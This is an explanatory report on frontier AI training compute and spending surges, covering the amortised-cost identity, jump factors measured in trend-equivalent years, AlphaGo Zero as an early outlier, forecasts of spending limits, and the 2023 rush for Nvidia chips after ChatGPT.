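# Spending surges and sudden jumps in frontier AI training compute

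## How money turns into training compute, and how to measure a jump

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers do to train an AI model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. It puts Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI trained in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much. Frontier training compute, the compute used to train the largest models of a given time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

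A developer can get more compute by spending more or by waiting for chips that do more arithmetic per dollar. The compute a dollar buys grows by about half each year, far less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute, so most of that growth has come from higher spending. The trend therefore depends on decisions by investors, company boards and governments, which can change much faster than chip technology. A spending surge is a rise in spending on AI compute that is clearly faster than the previous trend, such as the rush for AI chips after the release of ChatGPT. Governments have also raised spending rapidly for other purposes, as in the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. The main questions are how fast a company, a pool of investors or a state could raise spending on AI compute, and how large a jump in training compute would follow. Answering them requires first working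 out how money turns into training compute and how to measure a jump.

### From dollars to operations

A developer trains a language model by repeatedly feeding it text and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. The final training run, which excludes earlier experiments and failed attempts, produces the model the developer means to use. Training happens on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, wired together so that they can work on one model at once.

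The compute of a training run is the cluster's peak speed multiplied by the length of the run and by utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach. Price-performance, p, is the FLOP per second that one dollar of AI hardware buys. A cluster bought for K dollars has a peak speed of K × p, so a run of length T at utilisation u performs K × p × T × u operations.

It would be wrong to charge the whole of K to one run, because the cluster goes on to do other work. Accountants spread the price over the hardware's useful life, L, and the run carries only its share, S = K × T / L. This is the amortised training cost. Putting S in place of K gives the identity that connects money to compute:

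training compute = S × p × u × L

If the useful life L stays the same, it doesn't affect the growth rates. Compute then grows by the product of the growth factors for amortised spending, price-performance and utilisation.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) developed the standard version of this calculation in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer chips improve on it, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip bought a year before a run is worth about 72% of its price when the run starts. Their formula then counts about 32% of that starting value as a cost of the run for each year of use, which implies a useful life of roughly three years. For a three-month run on new chips, the hardware cost is about 8% of the chips' price.

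Epoch AI estimates that AI chips sold at the end of 2025 averaged 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, or about 9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic. If a billion dollars of these chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak (an assumption for illustration), they would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half of Grok 4's total. The run would account for about $90 million of the chips' purchase price. Chips make up on average 44% of the hardware and energy cost in the data of Cottier and colleagues, so the run's hardware and energy cost, including servers and networking, would be near $200 million.

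### Four sums that look alike

News about AI spending mixes up four quantities, and confusing them can produce errors of a factor of twenty or more.

The smallest figure is the cost of one final training run, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at $40 million for GPT-4, counting amortised hardware and energy. That figure leaves out experiments and research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the total compute for developing a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, and they put GPT-4's amortised hardware cost over its whole development at $90 million. Research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models they studied in detail, when equity is included.

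The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised figure. Sites have grown since. Epoch AI lists a 1.1-gigawatt data centre built for Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle with capital costs of $35 billion, and *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, puts the price of a gigawatt at nearly $40 billion. The purchase cost determines who can compete, because someone has to raise the money up front, but it is a poor guide to what one model costs. Even if the buildings lost value as quickly as the chips, a 100-day run on the whole of a $35 billion site would account for about $3 billion of its cost, and buildings lose value more slowly.

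A lab's yearly compute bill covers serving customers and research as well as training, and only part of it goes to final training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 at just under $10 billion, a pace of almost $40 billion a year. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023.

Industry capital expenditure (capex), the largest of the four, is what all the companies together spend on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for the main AI chips add up to about $39 billion of purchases in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in 2025 dollars, excluding buildings. A doubling of capex might mean that the largest training run has doubled, or equally that more people are using chatbots.

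### How much of the growth is money

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, their training cost has grown 3.5× a year, and the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance gives 5.2× a year, close to the measured 5× and well within its 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×.

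Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth come from logarithms, which turn a product into a sum:

ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.25 / 1.61 = 78%

ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 = 25%

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because the product is 5.2 rather than 5. Spending explains about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and better value for money explains about one quarter.

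Comparing two individual models gives a rough check that doesn't depend on fitted trends. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold, while the amortised cost, as estimated by Epoch AI, rose 250-fold, from $2 million to $500 million in 2023 dollars. On a log scale, higher spending accounts for 75% of the increase in compute. The rest is a 6.5-fold gain in FLOP per dollar over five years, or 1.44× a year, close to the chip-price figure. The cost estimates have only one significant digit, so the agreement is partly luck.

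Older work often gives a lower growth rate for training costs. Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier runs grew 2.4× a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), using 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they came out. Using cloud rental prices instead gave nearly the same growth rate, 2.5×, though the costs were twice as high on average. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to guess, raised the rate to about 3×. From GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the 2.4× rate pointed to a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. *Sovereign by necessity* gives growth rates of 2.4× a year since 2016 and 3.5× since 2020. Starting from GPT-4's cost, the slower rate gives about $300 million by July 2025 and the faster about $730 million, and Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million falls between them. The 2.4× figure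 is best treated as a historical rate, and anyone who combines it with the 5× compute trend will wrongly conclude that hardware improvements account for almost half of the growth in compute.

There is also a way to break down the growth without mentioning money. Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the physical ingredients of the largest runs, mostly from 2018 onward:

| Ingredient | Growth a year | Share of the growth |
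|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× a year. This is below the 4.2× trend that Epoch AI measured directly for the same kind of models, because many models lack data on at least one factor. For models with data on all three, the product grows 4.3× a year. Utilisation seems to have risen about 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, and Epoch AI left it out.

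In dollar terms, chip speed corresponds roughly to price-performance, while the number of chips and the length of the training run both count towards spending. Run length counts because keeping a cluster busy for twice as long doubles the amortised charge, even if nobody buys another chip. The number of chips and the length of the run together account for 73% of the physical growth, which is close to spending's share of the growth in dollar terms.

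Chip speed is a poor measure of value for money because faster chips have also cost more. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, and Epoch AI estimates its performance is roughly 200 times as high. Value for money therefore rose about 37-fold. Over the nine years between the two chips, speed rose around 1.8× a year, but about 1.2× a year of that reflects the rising price of a chip. The two breakdowns also cover different years and sets of models, so their numbers won't match exactly.

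In the physical version, a surge in spending can quickly increase the number of chips, if anyone has them to sell. Money can't buy next year's chips today, and a longer training run delays the model. Runs may soon stop getting longer anyway. Epoch AI notes that if training times stop rising, overall growth could slow after 2027 unless developers compensate with more chips.

### The jump factor and trend-equivalent years

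The jump factor, J, is the compute a developer reaches with a spending surge, divided by the compute the trend would have given at the same date. We compare against the same date because the trend already includes a large increase in spending each year. If a developer spends ten times as much on its largest run as it did a year ago, but the trend would have raised its spending to 3.5 times last year's level anyway, J is only about 2.9.

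A jump factor is easier to grasp as time. If compute normally grows by a factor g each year, then a jump of J puts the developer where the trend would have arrived τ years later, with

g^τ = J, so τ = ln J / ln g

A jump can be measured in trend-equivalent years, the number of years the trend would take to produce the same increase. Suppose spending surges to ten times the trend's level at that date, with price-performance and utilisation unchanged. At trend growth of 5× a year, the surge is worth ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.4 years. Against price-performance gains alone, at 1.49× a year, it is worth 2.30 / 0.40 = 5.8 years.

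Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The first is how much earlier a training run of that size happens than it otherwise would have. The second is how long someone with a flat budget would have to wait for chips to improve enough to match it. An academic group or a small state might reasonably care about the second. The first is the right one for the frontier, since the leading companies have not kept their budgets flat in any recent year.

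The logarithm also makes large surges less impressive than they sound. A hundredfold jump equals 2.9 years of growth at the usual rate, which is only twice as many years as a tenfold jump, though it costs ten times as much.

### When a jump counts as a discontinuity

AI Impacts, a research group interested in whether AI progress might come in sudden leaps, used a similar measure to look for earlier cases in the history of technology. The procedure in its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is to work out how many years of progress at the past rate separate the new data point from the last one, then subtract the years that actually passed. In its worked example, a quantity growing by two units a year stands at 600 units and reaches 800 five years later. That is 100 years of progress in five years, which makes it a 95-year discontinuity. With exponential growth, the method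 gives the same result as ln J / ln g, because J already compares the surge with the trend at the same date.

The convention is to report a jump only if it covers at least ten years of past progress in one step. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) labels jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large, and adds "robust" when a researcher judges that the jump clearly broke from an established trend. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so this share is more like an upper limit on how common jumps are.

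By that standard, a spending surge in AI could never qualify as a discontinuity if the baseline is growth of 5× a year. Ten years of growth at that rate is a factor of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million. Grok 4's training cost about $500 million, and ten million times that is dozens of times the annual output of the world economy. If the baseline is price-performance alone, ten years of progress is a factor of only 54. A 54-fold surge would then qualify, although it equals about two and a half years of growth at 5× a year.

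AI Impacts had the same problem with ships. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if the size of Royal Navy battleships, the best available stand-in for ships in general, was growing exponentially. It was only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself kept rising. Throughout, researchers used their judgement to choose the past trend and to decide when to accept that a faster period had begun. The choice of quantity mattered as much. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy per weight of explosive, but showed no clear progress in energy per dollar.

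The candidate growth rates for AI compute include those above and the growth in the world's total capacity from AI chips, which Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates at about 3.3× a year since 2022. A measure can also include better training methods, which achieve the same performance with fewer operations. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses Epoch AI's figure of 3× a year for these gains. Multiplying physical compute by such gains gives effective compute, which grows about 15× a year.

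| Baseline | Growth a year | What a tenfold jump is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute of the largest runs | 15× | 0.9 years |
| Training compute of the largest runs, since 2020 | 5× | 1.4 years |
| World stock of AI computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3× | 1.9 years |
| New AI chip capacity sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips, since 2023 | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
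| Price-performance, 2023 to mid-2024 only | 1.06× | about 40 years |

The last row is included as a warning, because price-performance has improved in spurts. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Measured against the recent trend, a tenfold surge would have been a 40-year discontinuity in mid-2024 and a 3.3-year one about a year later. The smoothed figure has changed too. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, from May 2026, quotes 1.37× a year from Epoch AI's dashboard, which would make the surge worth 7.3 years instead of 5.8.

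The compute trend is steadier, though it also depends on which models and years are included. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models grew 5.3× a year from 2010 onward and 4.2× a year after 2018. The post-2018 rate fell to 3.3× if the fit included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind that used far more compute than anything else of their day. For the top language models since about 2020, the rate was 5×. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year would put the largest model in March 2023 at about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 5× would put it at 3 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵. At all of these rates, a tenfold surge equals between 1.4 and 1.9 years of growth, so the choice of compute trend matters much less than the choice between compute and price-performance.

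The 5× annual growth rate may not last. Longer runs contributed 1.53× a year, which leaves about 3.3×, the same as the growth in world capacity. If this match is more than a coincidence (the periods differ), the largest runs have been using a roughly constant share of the world's AI chips for longer and longer. Once runs stop lengthening, the usual rate could drop towards 3.3×, and a surge of any given size would then equal more years of usual growth. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* gives an economic reason for doubt too. Under most assumptions in its model, training compute has been growing faster than a profit-maximising developer would choose, although some assumptions do allow this growth.

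In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Extending the trend from Grok 4 at 5× a year would put the largest run at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, fifty times that threshold. Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10²⁶, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Still, the 5× rate describes only the runs that use the most compute, and a developer could be years ahead of that trend yet have worse models than a rival with better methods.

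## AlphaGo Zero and the first forecasts of a spending limit, 2017 to 2022

In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, used far more compute than anyone before it to train two programs that play the board game Go. AlphaGo Master beat many top professionals online in January, and the stronger AlphaGo Zero followed in October. Outside game-playing, nobody trained a model on that scale until 2020 at the earliest. The two runs are the first clear case of one company jumping ahead of the compute trend, and they prompted the first serious attempts to estimate when developers would run out of money.

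### Where the compute went

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, starting with random moves against itself. Before each move, it searched ahead, using a neural network to evaluate about 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next round of searches better, and the cycle repeated over millions of games.

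Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's training compute went into playing games. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database, gives a rule of thumb that training a network on one example takes about three times as much compute as running it once. AlphaGo Zero ran its network about 1,600 times for each move and trained on each position about once on average, so playing must have used about 530 times as much compute as learning.

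This ratio helps explain a disagreement about how much compute the run used. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) uses 1,860 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a whole day, so this is 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI now lists only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times less, which puts AlphaGo Zero below AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The smaller figure seems to count only the learning. Multiplying it by 530 gives 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice Carey's figure. Carey relied on estimates that OpenAI intended to be accurate only within a factor of two or three.

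An estimate of spending has to include the games, because DeepMind had to run chips to play them. Including them leaves a range of 1.6 to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero. Similar estimates give about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaGo Master.

### How far ahead of the trend

Before AlphaGo Master, the largest training run was Google's translation system GNMT, which took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016. AlphaGo Master used about 22 times as much four months later. The size of AlphaGo Zero's jump depends on how much growth one would have expected from other developers in the 13 months after GNMT.

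| Growth expected after GNMT | Largest run by October 2017 (FLOP) | AlphaGo Zero's jump factor | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year, the trend as OpenAI saw it in 2018 | 7.6 × 10²² | 2 to 5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 5.3× a year, Epoch AI's rate for 2010 to 2024 | 3.9 × 10²² | 4 to 9 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| None, which is what happened | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 24 to 53 | 2.6 to 3.8 |

The last row gives the number of years general-purpose models actually took to catch up. If AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, the first to pass it was GPT-3 in May 2020, two years and seven months later. If it used 3.5 × 10²³, GPT-3 fell just short, and the first was Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a language model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, in August 2021, nearly four years after AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted only two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and five by 2020.

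The first row shows why the run looked less strange at the time. The largest runs had grown about elevenfold a year between 2012 and GNMT, so anyone who extended that trend by another year would have expected a run nearly as big as AlphaGo Zero. But growth outside games had already slowed, to a little under 3× a year from GNMT to GPT-3, and DeepMind's two runs made the slowdown hard to see for a while.

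Epoch AI leaves both AlphaGo systems out of its main frontier trend because including them makes growth look faster before 2017 and slower afterwards. It also regards them as poor examples of modern machine learning, since most of their compute went into simulating games. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tested how the two systems affect a trend line fitted to record-setting models from 2016 to 2022. The line explained 93% of the variation in compute (on a log scale) without them and 66% with them.

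Excluding these outliers makes sense when estimating how fast a typical frontier run is growing. It makes less sense when estimating how far one company can get ahead, because the outliers are the evidence for that. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that a drastic change in funding explained the very large models that began to appear around 2016, but they were not confident that these models formed a separate category.

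### A small bill for Google

Estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost range from about $1 million to $35 million, mostly because they count different things. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said that the hardware had cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Carey also reached $35 million, by pricing the final run at the $6.50 an hour that Google charged the public for a TPU. Google's own costs were probably about a tenth of that price, which would make the final run about $3 million. Carey's final estimate, which allowed for earlier experiments, was roughly $10 million.

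The amortised method gives a lower cost for AlphaGo Zero. Its longest run lasted 40 days. If that run used all $35 million of hardware exclusively, and the hardware lost value at the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, the run would have used up about $1.2 million of the hardware's value. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of $2 million for GPT-3, which needed a similar amount of compute. Sevilla and colleagues compare $35 million for AlphaGo Zero with $4.6 million for GPT-3, which makes DeepMind's run look much more expensive than it was.

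AlphaGo Zero's shorter, three-day training run used about 2,000 TPUs, according to Modern Descartes' *AlphaGo Zero*, and Aja Huang of DeepMind confirmed the number. The four TPUs shown in a chart from DeepMind (2017) were used for playing matches.

Even the highest estimate, $35 million, was only about 0.2% of the $16.6 billion that Google spent on research and development in 2017. DeepMind used a large number of chips that Google already had for one experiment lasting a few weeks, so it didn't need to find an investor or persuade anyone that Go would make money. The experiment ended before DeepMind found out how strong the program could become. "We needed the computers for something else," Hassabis said at a Google event in Toronto, according to the American Go Association.

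Rivals had little reason to respond to AlphaGo Zero, since ignoring it lost them no customers. Those who did follow were mostly curious about the method. Facebook trained its version, ELF OpenGo, on 2,000 GPUs for more than a week, while volunteers donated computer time for more than a year to train the open-source Leela Zero. Jane Street, a trading firm, described both efforts when it introduced a Go program that one of its employees had started as a personal project. That program was meant to learn faster on less hardware. The computing needed has since fallen much further. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, reached a level comparable to the original AlphaGo with seven GPUs in five months.

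AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a rich company can exceed the compute trend several times over whenever it likes, at least while the largest training runs are cheap. It is weak evidence about a spending race, because DeepMind's spending didn't lead others to spend more, and the next non-game model of that size came from a different line of research.

### When would the money run out?

In 2018 OpenAI's "AI and Compute" drew attention to how quickly the largest training runs were growing. It found that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made neural networks popular. Compute for the largest runs had doubled about every three and a half months. Better chips had helped, but OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them.

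OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. The largest runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, and companies could redirect to training the much bigger fleets they owned for serving existing models. OpenAI named the world's total hardware budget of $1 trillion a year as a distant limit but gave no date for reaching it. That budget is about 200,000 times $5 million, and at the rate costs were then rising, a single run would have needed all of it by about 2025.

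Carey worked the problem through a few weeks later. Compute was growing tenfold in a little under a year, while the price of compute was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. On Carey's figures, the cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, the remaining question was how much anyone could pay:

- For a private company, Carey set the ceiling at $20 billion, about what Amazon and Google each spent on research and development in a year. The trend would get there in 3.5 to 4.5 years, or between early 2022 and early 2023.
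- For the American government, the ceiling was $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The trend would reach it in 5 to 6 years, by the middle of 2024 at the latest.

Carey made a small algebra error, subtracting the yearly improvement in price from the number of years compute took to grow tenfold instead of from the yearly growth in compute. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, and the government's limit arrives about half a year sooner. That difference is minor compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the forecast. Carey also presented the dates as upper bounds and noted that growth could stop earlier if AI proved less useful than people hoped. A thousandfold gain from specialised chips would extend the growth by only another three to four years.

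The trend stopped much earlier. If the largest runs had kept growing tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, one in July 2025 would have used nearly 10³¹ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, used about 5 × 10²⁶, some 17,000 times less. Its amortised cost was about $500 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to final training runs. Both training costs were far below Carey's private ceiling of $20 billion.

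But $20 billion now looks low as a limit on what companies could afford. The data centre at New Carlisle cost $35 billion, and Anthropic's bill for compute of all kinds is almost $40 billion a year. Carey used the research budgets of 2017 as a guide to what companies could spend, but that amount kept growing. Spending on training also rose, though more slowly than the trend implied.

Carey wanted dates because they would show which milestones AI could pass before the money ran out. One milestone was the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years. The median of the available estimates, 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, puts this at about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Carey expected the trend to reach within three and a half years. Grok 4 came close after seven years, and it cost far less than the billions that Carey's assumptions implied. *On AI and Compute*, a reply to Carey and to the researcher Ben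 Garfinkel, argued that a trend which soon stops can still matter if it passes the brain's compute first. The seven-year wait suggests that a slower trend can also reach that level.

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, assumed slower spending growth in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a report on when AI might transform the economy. Cotra assumed that someone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025, and that the largest budget would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. On these assumptions, spending would reach that limit in the early 2040s. The 2025 figure has held up well, as Grok 4 cost about half that much. But doubling every two years is growth of only about 1.4× a year, and training costs have recently been growing 3.5× a year. If that pace continued from Grok 4, a single run would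 cost 1% of American GDP, around $300 billion, by about 2030. That is more than a decade earlier than in Cotra's forecast, almost entirely because spending grows faster.

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected the cost of training if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI had reported. They used this projection to show that the trend had to break, since the cost of one model would pass the whole of American GDP in 2026. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Lohn and Musser concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulty made the pace unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun. Lohn returned to the question in 2023 with Epoch AI's data and found that growth at the frontier had slowed after about 2017. In 2026 the most expensive run with a public cost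 estimate is still Grok 4, at about 0.002% of American GDP.

The slowdown came when the largest runs cost a few million dollars, thousands of times below Carey's private ceiling, so a simple lack of money can't explain it. Epoch AI suggests that before 2018 researchers had been catching up with hardware that was already available. Once runs grew beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Sevilla and colleagues add the chip shortage that began in 2020, the shortage of engineers who could split one model across thousands of chips, and limited budgets. OpenAI, for instance, had $500 million of computing credits from Microsoft, about a hundred times what GPT-3 cost, but those credits also had to cover all the company's other experiments. Another probable reason is that hardly anyone yet had a product that would earn back the cost of a much larger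 run.

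## The rush for AI chips after ChatGPT, 2023 to early 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its popularity suggested that language models could earn back the cost of much larger training runs, and within months companies of every kind wanted AI chips. Nvidia, which sold most of them, earned five times as much revenue from data centres at the end of 2023 as a year before. This is the clearest surge in AI spending so far. It quickly raised the total amount of AI compute in the world, but the largest training runs kept growing at about their usual rate.

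### From launch to surge in half a year

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose modestly at first. It was $3.6 billion in the quarter to January 2023, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA's Data Center 'Tipping Point' Tempts A.I. Brink with Cloud Giants*, and $4.3 billion in the next. In May 2023, Nvidia (2023) forecast total revenue of $11 billion for the quarter to July, 53% more than in the quarter just ended, and said it was increasing supply to meet "surging demand". In August, it reported that total revenue for the quarter had reached $13.5 billion and that data-centre revenue had risen 141% from the quarter before.

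| Quarter ending | Data-centre revenue | Multiple of the January 2023 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | $3.6 billion | 1.0 |
| April 2023 | $4.3 billion | 1.2 |
| July 2023 | $10.3 billion | 2.9 |
| October 2023 | $14.5 billion | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | $18.4 billion | 5.1 |
| April 2024 | $22.6 billion | 6.3 |

Chips drove most of Nvidia's sales growth. CRN's *Nvidia Triples Revenue As AI Chip Demand Stays Strong* reported that sales of AI chips and systems rose 324% from a year earlier in the quarter to October 2023, while sales of networking equipment rose 155%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year. In the full year to January 2024, Nvidia's revenue from AI chips and servers was $38.9 billion, 3.4 times the previous year's. The full-year increase was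 smaller because sales were slow in the early months of 2023.

Computing power grew even faster than revenue. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Measured against the later rate, the 2023 surge had a jump factor of 6 / 2.5 = 2.4, equivalent to about one year of growth at that rate.

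### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, so these growth rates rest on estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps:

1. Take Nvidia's "compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment, and assume that 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware.
2. Divide that revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say when they present results.
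3. Divide each model's revenue by its average price to get the number of chips.
4. Convert the chips into H100-equivalents. The H100 was Nvidia's main AI chip in 2023, and a chip that does half as many 8-bit operations a second counts as half an H100.

As a rough estimate, Nvidia sold about 980,000 H100s in the year to January 2024. This assumes that 97% of the $38.9 billion was hardware and that H100s made up 80% of that, at about $30,700 each. Epoch AI's more detailed estimates add up to about 890,000 for the calendar year 2023.

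Two figures help check the method. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million H100s and their successors, H200s, outside China by October 2025, and the model gives 4.3 million. The market research firm Omdia estimated nearly half a million H100s and older A100s for the quarter to October 2023, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*. Epoch AI estimates about 400,000 for July to September, including the versions Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that most of its estimates have a 90% interval spanning a factor of about two, so a difference of this size is not surprising.

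Epoch AI's quarterly data also show what the growth consisted of:

| Nvidia's AI chips | Last quarter of 2022 | Last quarter of 2023 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold | 174,000 | 466,000 | 2.7× |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 77,000 | 450,000 | 5.8× |
| Cost to buyers | $2.5 billion | $11.4 billion | 4.6× |

The number of chips less than tripled. The rest of the increase in computing power came from the switch to the H100, which does about three times as much arithmetic as the A100 it replaced. Nvidia was already shipping the H100 before ChatGPT came out, so demand surged just as a much faster chip was entering production. A year earlier, the same rise in computing power would have required far more chips.

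The H100 was also more expensive, so buyers didn't get much more computing power per dollar. The costs in the table assume a price of $25,000 per H100, which implies that computing power per dollar rose by 28% over the year. At the higher prices that Epoch AI considers likely for 2022 and 2023, spending rose 5.2-fold and computing power per dollar rose by only about 13%. Spending therefore accounts for roughly 90% of the growth in computing power on a log scale.

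### More AI chips from the same budgets

The largest buyers did not raise their overall investment in 2023. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023.

Part of this flatness comes from accounting dates. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their 2023 figures exclude most of the surge. But the other three companies report by calendar year, and their combined capex fell from $126 billion to $113 billion. Most of the fall was at Amazon, whose total also includes warehouses and other logistics.

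The five companies could buy more AI chips because chips were still a small part of their budgets. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by $32.5 billion between its 2023 and 2024 financial years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, quoted by TipRanks, said large cloud providers accounted for more than half of that revenue in the quarter to January 2024. If they also accounted for half of the year's increase, they spent about $16 billion more, equal to 11% of the five companies' capex.

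There is good evidence that the companies found the money for AI chips by buying less of other things. Spending on AI chips more than tripled in 2023 while total server shipments fell 8%, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro reported by Telecompetitor. Meta cut its capital spending forecast for 2023 from $30–33 billion to $27–30 billion, partly because of savings "particularly on non-AI servers". DIGITIMES found that purchases of AI servers in the second half of the year squeezed American cloud companies' budgets for general-purpose servers. In August 2023, Huang advised companies to "divert their capital budget to accelerated computing", according to GovConWire's *NVIDIA Logs Record Q2 Fiscal 2024 Revenue Growth*.

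Dell'Oro also attributed the fall in ordinary servers to excess stock. Business customers and resellers had ordered more than they needed during the supply problems of 2022 and were still using it up in 2023, according to Blocks and Files. This probably accounts for part of the drop, and it would have made the switch easier, since a company with spare servers can put off buying more.

The fastest way for a company to pay for a surge is to move money within its budget, because it doesn't have to raise new capital. But it can redirect its spending on ordinary servers to AI chips only once, and from 2024 total capex also rose steeply.

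Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, which left more than a third with other buyers. Nvidia (2024) listed specialist GPU cloud companies, software and internet firms, carmakers, banks and healthcare companies among its customers in its results for the quarter to January 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for about a fifth of sales until October 2023, when the American government banned the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia had designed for them.

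### Up to a year's wait

Supply could not keep up with demand. By November 2023, server makers such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were taking 36 to 52 weeks to deliver servers with Nvidia's GPUs, according to an Omdia report that SiliconANGLE (2023) covered. Omdia expected Microsoft and Meta to receive more than 150,000 H100s each by the end of the year, three times as many as Google, Amazon or Oracle. Google needed fewer because it also uses its own TPUs.

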